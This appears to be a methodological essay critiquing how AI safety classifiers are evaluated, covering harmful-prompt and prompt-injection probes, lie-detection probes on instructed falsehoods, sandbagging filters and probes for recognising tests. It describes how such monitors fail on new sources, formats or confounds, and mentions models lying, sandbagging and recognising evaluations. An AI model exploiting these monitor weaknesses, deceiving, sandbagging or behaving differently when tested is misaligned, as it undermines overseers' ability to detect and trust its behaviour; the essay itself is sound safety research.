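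People who want to make a bomb tend to mention bombs, and a classifier that ignored this would be worse in use. Words are therefore legitimate evidence, as long as they have about the same relation to harm in deployment as in the benchmark. Suppose "kill" appears in 20% of the benchmark's harmful prompts and 0.1% of its harmless ones, because the harmless ones came from a collection of general-knowledge questions. Among programmers, who ask how to kill a frozen process, the word might appear in 2% of harmless prompts. A classifier that relied on it would still catch 20% of the harmful prompts, but its false-positive rate would be 20 times as high.

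Checking whether a classifier relies on particular words is less useful than testing it on harmless prompts that contain them. If the evaluation set has no such prompts, the classifier will probably look better than it is in use.

### Minimal pairs

Wu and Wei's remedy is to build the set from minimal pairs, two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. The language model Claude rewrote each harmful request in the words of an ordinary user, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of those words as possible. In one pair, a question about printing passable banknotes at home becomes a question about printing stage money.

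Even in pairs, some words can appear more often on one side. While Claude was writing the pairs, a program counted how often each word appeared in only the harmful or only the harmless version. Once the difference for a word reached 30 pairs, Claude received an instruction to use it on the other side. When the writing ended, "never" had still appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than only on the harmless side. Further editing reduced this difference to 7,377 of about 523,000 pairs. The remaining imbalance is weak for any one word, but a classifier can add up many weak cues, as the summing rule did with noise features.

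Another rule may have created new cues. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful version contained one of a few obvious words, such as "steal" or "hack", but they allowed those words in the harmless version. If one of these words appears in the set, it therefore marks a harmless request, whereas in deployment it would usually mark a harmful one.

Wu and Wei also used templates to build pairs of true and false statements from a public database of facts. The statements in each pair differ only in the last item, such as a person's birthplace. In two of the relations used for testing, the spelling partly reveals the answer. In one of these, given names, the true name often resembles the full name in the question, unlike the false one. A classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on the other relation. Wu and Wei reported this but didn't change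 the test set.

Another set tests for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim. Wu and Wei wanted facts that the language models had learned, so they kept only the pairs of true and false statements in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, labeled both statements correctly. Of about 576,000 pairs, 71,708 (12%) passed.

The study treats the facts that passed its filter as known to the small model, but many could have passed by luck. A model that knew nothing and answered "yes" 90% of the time would pass 9% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.1). The filter also used a close relative of seven of the 20 language models in the study. It kept cases that the relative got right, which is the reverse of adversarial filtering and may favour that family.

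Minimal pairs make it hard to classify prompts by vocabulary alone, but their mix of prompts doesn't match any deployment. Half the prompts are harmful, and every harmless one closely imitates a harmful one. Ordinary harmless prompts are mostly easier to recognise, so a classifier will probably look worse on the pairs than it would in deployment. Doubtful labels also lower its score. A check of the harmful-request pairs flagged 5.26%, mostly because the harmful version seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept the flagged pairs. If all of those pairs really contained two harmless requests, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.97.

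### Holding out a whole dataset

Testing a classifier on a dataset excluded from training can also show whether it has learned more than patterns specific to its training datasets. Fomin (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts this way in *When Benchmarks Lie*. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or other data that an AI agent reads.

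The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four language models. Fomin first scored them with five-fold cross-validation, where every fold contains prompts from every dataset. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, training a probe on all the datasets but one and testing it on the one left out, with each dataset left out once. Fomin treated two closely related datasets as one, so there were 17 rounds.

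| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

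The benchmark's design explains much of the high cross-validated score. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For example, every Enron email is harmless and every HarmBench prompt is malicious, so anything that identifies the source also predicts the label. Adding more prompts from these two datasets wouldn't help distinguish a classifier that detects malicious intent from one that detects the source, because neither dataset contains both kinds of prompt.

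The class shares that Fomin reports imply that a classifier that identified the source of every prompt, and used no other information, could label about 90% of the 105,000 prompts correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.97. Recognising the source is also easy. A separate classifier trained to name the dataset was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's activations, and 96.6% of the time when those activations were first processed by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a larger number of mostly inactive features.

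Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets with a more even mix of classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin held out the whole dataset. These datasets may differ in what their makers counted as malicious, as well as in style and topic. If their definitions differ, no classifier could correct for that from the prompts alone.

### A gap caused by shift

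The gap between the two columns reflects a distribution shift, because holding out a dataset measures performance on a different source. It is not optimism from choosing features with the test labels, since Fomin's main probes used every activation in a layer rather than a selected subset. Six of the datasets also came with separate official test sets, on which the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997, practically the same as in cross-validation. The cross-validated score was therefore a good estimate of C, the performance on fresh prompts from the same sources. The gap between the columns is not exactly the shift gap C − D, because the held-out dataset is also curated.

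Fomin's pooled AUROC may overstate the gap because it combines the scores of 17 probes trained on different mixtures. Such scores may not share a scale, and the best threshold did vary widely between probes. Pooling counts these differences as errors, even if each probe ranks the prompts in its own test set well.

Other choices make the gap look smaller. Fomin chose the layer and token position for each model partly by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which favours the second column of scores. Also, 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so when Fomin held out one harmless dataset, copies of some of its prompts were still in the training data.

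Holding out one dataset is a weak test if a closely related dataset stays in the training data. For AdvBench and HarmBench, grouped as one category, Fomin reports a detection rate of 71% when only one dataset was held out at a time, but 45% when the whole category was removed from training.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the classifier against an adversary trained to identify the source dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

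For the least successful method, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset and removed them before training. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. Some of the information that identifies a dataset must therefore also be legitimate evidence of harm, since it helps to recognise malicious prompts from elsewhere. But the effect varied greatly, so the same directions can evidently help on some datasets and mislead on others. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools.

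Fomin also reports that the classifier gave these 16 directions about 23 times as much weight as chance would predict. This is weaker support for the reply, because a classifier that relied purely on source would do the same when most sources have only one class.

In this second use of prompt sets, mixing the same datasets in training and testing makes a monitoring system look safer than it would be on prompts from a new source. The loss in performance also varies unpredictably around its average. With Llama, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts but only 43% of HarmBench prompts when each dataset was held out. It caught 99% of InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

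The false alarm rate also varied between datasets. Llama's probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset of everyday instructions, but 17% of the Enron emails. If a company used it to screen work emails and attacks were rare, almost every alert would be false. Fomin cautions that the held-out score may overestimate or underestimate performance in deployment, depending on how closely the datasets resemble real traffic.

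## Detectors of deception tested on filtered transcripts

Researchers can collect harmful prompts from existing sources, but nobody has a large stock of confirmed lies by language models. To test a deception detector, they usually have to instruct a model to give false answers and then check that it did. Both the instruction and the check affect what ends up in the evaluation set.

### From instruction to AUROC

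A typical study has five steps, and selection can enter at each:

1. The researchers put questions to a model under two kinds of system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), one that leads to honest answers and one that leads to false ones. If the prompt predicts the label, a probe can score well by recognising the prompt. This adds to the shift gap, because a model that lies in use will rarely have received such an instruction.
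2. A judge labels each answer. If the judge's idea of a lie differs from the users' idea, that also adds to the shift gap.
3. The researchers drop answers that fail the check. Like any filter fixed in advance, this affects the shift gap and not the optimism.
4. They choose a layer of the model, and perhaps the prompts used to train the probe. If they choose by the score on the reporting sample, the score gains optimism.
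5. They report an AUROC. If they report only the best of several probes, that adds optimism as well.

### A filter with three models and a judge

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) yes-or-no factual questions. The models answered truthfully when given the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but gave the persona's false answer when given one of 15 persona prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". The other personas include a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe.

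Llama 3.3 70B then judged each pair of answers. A question stayed only if all three models had answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly incorrectly as the persona. The first author reviewed the 1,630 questions that passed, and 1,486 remained after this review and some balancing of yes and no. With two answers to each question from each of the three models, there are 8,916 responses.

This filter favours blunt falsehoods because the judge's instructions reject persona answers that are hedged, conditional or true in substance with some persona flavour. Claude Opus 4.8 also adapted the questions to the filter by studying the failures in each batch and proposing new questions until about 100 per persona had passed. Requiring all three models to pass is also strict. If each model independently passed on 80% of questions, only 51% of questions would survive. The paper gives the counts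 before and after the human review but not the number of questions the judge rejected, so readers can't calculate bounds from the share of dropped cases.

The rule does have an advantage, since all three models face the same questions.

Llama was both judge and test subject, which could have favoured probes on Llama if its verdicts and activations respond to the same cues. The scores show no clear sign of this. In the harder of the two main tests, the researchers' own probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

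### One persona prompt for both answers

In the dataset as generated, the system prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. They also built three small tests, each of which reverses a confound, meaning a property that usually accompanies truth in the data used to train probes:

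- Likelihood: a quiz that awards points for wrong answers makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but leaves the model free to answer either way.
- Compliance: the prompt demands a format, such as square brackets, and only the false answer obeys it.

They tested a new probe and eight earlier ones, one of them in two versions. The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every false answer as more truthful than the true ones.

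| Probe and its training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth: true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie: the same statements as chat answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou RepE: facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
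| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: nearly the same data | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay: characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie: replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat: true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
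| MacDiarmid: "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description: "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements, plus answers that obey or defy an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A study that reported only the first column would have shown seven probes scoring between 0.86 and 0.98. With a shared prompt, two of them score below chance. The Cundy probe's score hardly changes, which fits the explanation, because its training data already paired true and false answers under the same prompt.

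Pasting in an answer that the model would not have given under that prompt might itself make a probe fail. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the assistant prompt instead. The Cooney probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and the average over all ten probes rose from 0.676 to 0.798, so pasting alone doesn't explain the failures.

The filter makes these failures more convincing, because the probes failed even on blunt falsehoods. It also makes the new probe's score of 0.976 less convincing, because hedged or half-true answers would probably be harder to classify.

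In the test behind the compliance column, truth and compliance are always opposed, so a probe that responds to both can score near 0 if compliance has slightly more weight. In actual use, some lies follow the instructions and others break them, so the same probe would do better. The column therefore shows what a probe responds to, but it doesn't estimate D.

Von Klinski and colleagues built their probe to withstand these confounds, so, as they note, its perfect scores on the three tests are expected. They also report results for several earlier versions on the persona data, which makes the final version the best of a handful. Luck can't have raised its score much, because with 1,486 questions the standard error of an AUROC near 0.98 is only about 0.003. Confounds that nobody has tested for are a bigger worry. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on all three reversed tests but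 only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so something those tests don't cover must have caused the low score.

### Choosing the layer

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and a probe can read any of them. Von Klinski and colleagues held out part of each probe's training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on that held-out data. They did not use the persona answers to choose the layer, so the choice does not inflate the scores in the table.

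They made exceptions for the Goldowsky-Dill RepE and Self-Description probes, for which the rule would have picked unusually early layers, 4 and 5. They instead chose the layers that did best on an older dataset of deceptive role-play, 22 and 36. According to von Klinski and colleagues, this matches the procedure of the probes' original developers and gives these two probes an advantage, since the role-play dataset resembles the persona data more closely than simple facts do.

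The advantage was uneven. For the RepE probe, the later layer raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 with separate prompts but lowered it from 0.472 to 0.438 with the shared prompt. For the Self-Description probe, it lowered the AUROC from 0.470 to 0.196 with separate prompts and raised it from 0.474 to 0.655 with the shared prompt. The other earlier probes had no such option, so comparisons among the earlier probes are slightly unfair, but the exception was not made in favour of the new probe.

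### The best probe for each dataset

The choice of training prompts can affect a probe's performance far more than the choice of layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for the model Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a factual statement followed an honest or a dishonest instruction. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers.

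They then wrote 16 pairs of instructions, each for one type of deception, such as evasion, forgery or a white lie, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on held-out cases | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 probes on each dataset | 0.797 |

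The second figure is a fair estimate, because the researchers chose that probe on 50 cases from each of three datasets and did not use those cases again. One of the three, AI Liar, is listed with only 54 cases. If that is its full size, just four were left for scoring. For the third figure, they ran every probe on a dataset and reported the highest score, so they selected the probe on the same data they used to report its performance. They disclose this and call it a "post-hoc oracle".

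Part of the 0.076 gap between the last two rows therefore comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. With datasets of these sizes, the standard error of an AUROC is typically about 0.04. If the 16 probes were equally good and independent, the highest score would exceed that probe's true value by about 1.77 × 0.04 = 0.07 on average, which is nearly the whole gap. But the probes are correlated and differ in quality.

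Natarajan and colleagues provide the means for a better estimate. They split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other, repeating this ten times. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and the rank correlation between the two halves averaged 0.69. If r is the correlation between halves, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of scores on the full dataset:

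**reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.38 / 1.69 ≈ 0.82**

About 18% of the variance among the 16 measured scores is then noise, and the same share of the winner's lead over the average probe is luck. The paper doesn't give the average probe's score. If it is close to the baseline's 0.689, the lead is 0.108 and luck accounts for about 0.02 of it. The winners would then score about 0.78 on fresh cases from the same datasets, so most of their lead over the baseline is probably real.

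Natarajan and colleagues report only ranks for the held-out halves, not the AUROCs that could have settled this. On the assumptions above, the chosen probes should average about 0.77 there, a little lower because choosing on half the cases is noisier. An average near 0.72 would have meant that picking a probe for each dataset is no better than using a single good one.

The average also hides large differences. On one dataset, where the model has to double down on an earlier lie, the best probe beat the baseline by 0.162, but the rank correlation between halves was only 0.20. This implies about two-thirds of the variance among the probes is noise, so the data hardly show which probe is best for this kind of lie.

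Datasets also differ in length, format and topic, so a real difference between them may not come from the type of deception. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues generated 16 synthetic datasets, one for each type. The probe matching the dataset's type ranked among the top three on eight datasets, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the baseline on 12 of the 16, which is suggestive but could be luck (two-sided sign test, p = 0.08).

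The type therefore seems to matter, but only for some types. The test was also easy, because the model was instructed to engage in the named behaviour and the probe's training prompts had described the same behaviour in other words. The paper's claim that this confirms the 0.797 as achievable in advance is too strong, since nobody chose a probe for the ten original datasets before seeing the scores.

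The same study shows how misleading a random split within a dataset would have been. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20% scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, while the baseline, trained on data from elsewhere, averaged 0.689. Fomin's classifiers of malicious prompts showed the same pattern.

### Correct answers labelled as deceptive

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) checked whether models had lied and kept the cases that failed the check. Four Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once honestly and once after being told to give a false answer. A program searched each supposedly false answer for the correct one and counted the lie as verified if the correct answer was absent.

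| Model | Probe's AUROC | Verified lies, all questions | Verified lies, MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 71.2% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 59.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 65.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 61.6% | 48.8% |

A third of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On those, the 4B model gave a verified false answer only about a third of the time. Most of its other "deceptive" answers were presumably correct.

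Kumar scored verified and unverified lies separately and found why the AUROC was nearly perfect despite so many doubtful labels. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 with verified lies and 0.999 with unverified ones, because the probe detects that the model is working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not the answer is false.

This matters to anyone who wants to catch false answers. Suppose the 408 unverified answers of the 4B model count as honest, and the probe scores them like the verified lies. A lie then outranks an answer given under the honest prompt 99.8% of the time and an unverified answer half the time, so the AUROC is (1,000 × 0.998 + 408 × 0.5)/1,408, or about 0.85.

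Filtering cases can hide a problem with a detector even when it doesn't change the score. Kumar kept the unverified answers to avoid selection bias. Dropping them would have left the AUROC at about 0.998, because the probe did equally well on both groups, but it would have hidden that the probe also flags correct answers.

The program's classifications are rough. It accepted one reply as a lie because the reply used "World War II" where the answer key had "WWII". The verified shares may therefore be too high or too low.

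A classifier given only the words of the answers scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so vocabulary was not the problem here that it is in many sets of harmful prompts.

Kumar did filter a fourth planned dataset, on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), keeping only questions that the model answered correctly when honest and incorrectly when told to underperform. At most one of up to 2,000 questions per model passed. The questions may have been too hard for the models, or the instruction too weak. The filter removed the kind of deception that Kumar considers arguably the most important for safety.

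### A robustness result that depends on the layer

Kumar also tested the probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B, so the largest model's probe was no better than chance. When the training data also included four of the styles, the probes for the 4B and 27B models scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure.

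Its own control weakens this conclusion. In the second experiment, a 27B probe trained without any extra styles averaged 0.92 over the eight styles, compared with 0.485 in the first. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, which was 27 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. If so, changing the layer raised the score by over 0.4, while the extra styles added only 0.06 on the four unseen styles. The 4B probe without extra styles also improved, from 0.76 to 0.91, but Kumar mentions no change of layer for that probe.

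On the original data, every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996. Because these scores are so close, picking the layer with the highest one barely inflates the reported AUROC, but the choice is nearly random, and the layers behave very differently on transcripts in another style. A team could instead choose the layer using a separate set of varied transcripts, or report results for several layers.

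### What counts as a lie

All of these scores were calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems.

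The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be similar. To tell a reflex from deception, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

A model that lies may also be role-playing. Many datasets put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, and it is unclear whether a model that lies in such a scenario intends to deceive anyone.

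Finally, a prompt may change what the model treats as true. The model could then sincerely give an answer that contradicts the one it gives in another context.

One way to avoid the question of intent is to detect lies instead of deception. Smith and colleagues cite Liars' Bench, a set of honest and dishonest model outputs in which a statement counts as a lie if the model believes it is false. They consider this useful but expect similar difficulties, because the label still depends on what a model believes.

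Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any answer that contradicts the model's default belief, even if the model is playing a flat-earther. To find that belief, they sample five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and treat a consistent answer as the default. Their reason for this definition is that users see the same false content whatever the model's motive. That is a good reason for a detector of falsehoods, but a weaker one for a detector of scheming.

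The choice of which statements count as honest can reverse a result. If a persona's claims counted as honest and the truth as a departure from its beliefs, the order of every pair would reverse, and the Cooney probe's 0.328 with the shared prompt would become 0.672. With the same activations, the probe would then look mediocre instead of worse than chance.

Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The baseline probe flagged the model's truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond to a departure from the assigned role.

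### Probes for recognising tests

Because models can recognise a test, some researchers train probes to separate test prompts from real ones. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B from six training sets. For each set, they tried all 80 layers on part of the public SAD benchmark, kept the layer with the highest AUROC, and reported that AUROC. The six scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.829.

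Choosing the best layer on the same sample used to report its score probably inflates that score only modestly. With 400 cases in equal classes, the best of 80 equally good and independent layers would score about 0.05 too high at this level of performance, and the inflation should be smaller here because neighbouring layers are far from independent. The random directions used as controls did not benefit from a choice of layer, but the gap between their score of 0.517 and the best one-question probe's 0.816 is too large for luck to explain.

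It is less clear what the score measures. Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four deception datasets, and it classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each as test-like. But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, while real users write casually, so the score may reflect format rather than context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from context by also collecting casual test prompts and real requests rewritten as benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), standard probes in that study mainly tracked format, although training on prompts that vary format and context separately recovered a real signal.

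Training and test data can be kept fully separate here. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, none of them from the four datasets used to test it. This rules out reuse of test cases, but the result still depends on how the pairs are worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that probes built from two framings of the same concept are much less similar than probes built from two halves of the items under one framing. Even the ranking of the models changes with the prompt. Averaging over several prompts can correct this, but adding test items can't.

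### Measured and unmeasured distortions

The best-documented distortion in these studies comes from system prompts that reveal the label. Von Klinski and colleagues measured it by giving both answers the same prompt, and Kumar by scoring the failed lies separately. Both found that the usual test overstated how well probes detect false answers. Two of the studies chose the best probe or layer on the same sample they used to report results, but neither measured how much this inflated those results. The estimate of 0.02 for the best probe per dataset is based on rank correlations and a guess about the average probe.

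A judge filter that keeps only blunt falsehoods would plausibly raise the AUROC, but none of these studies measures this effect or reports scores for the answers that a judge rejected. The rejected answers already exist, and a probe can score them in seconds. Most of the work would be having people label a random sample of them.
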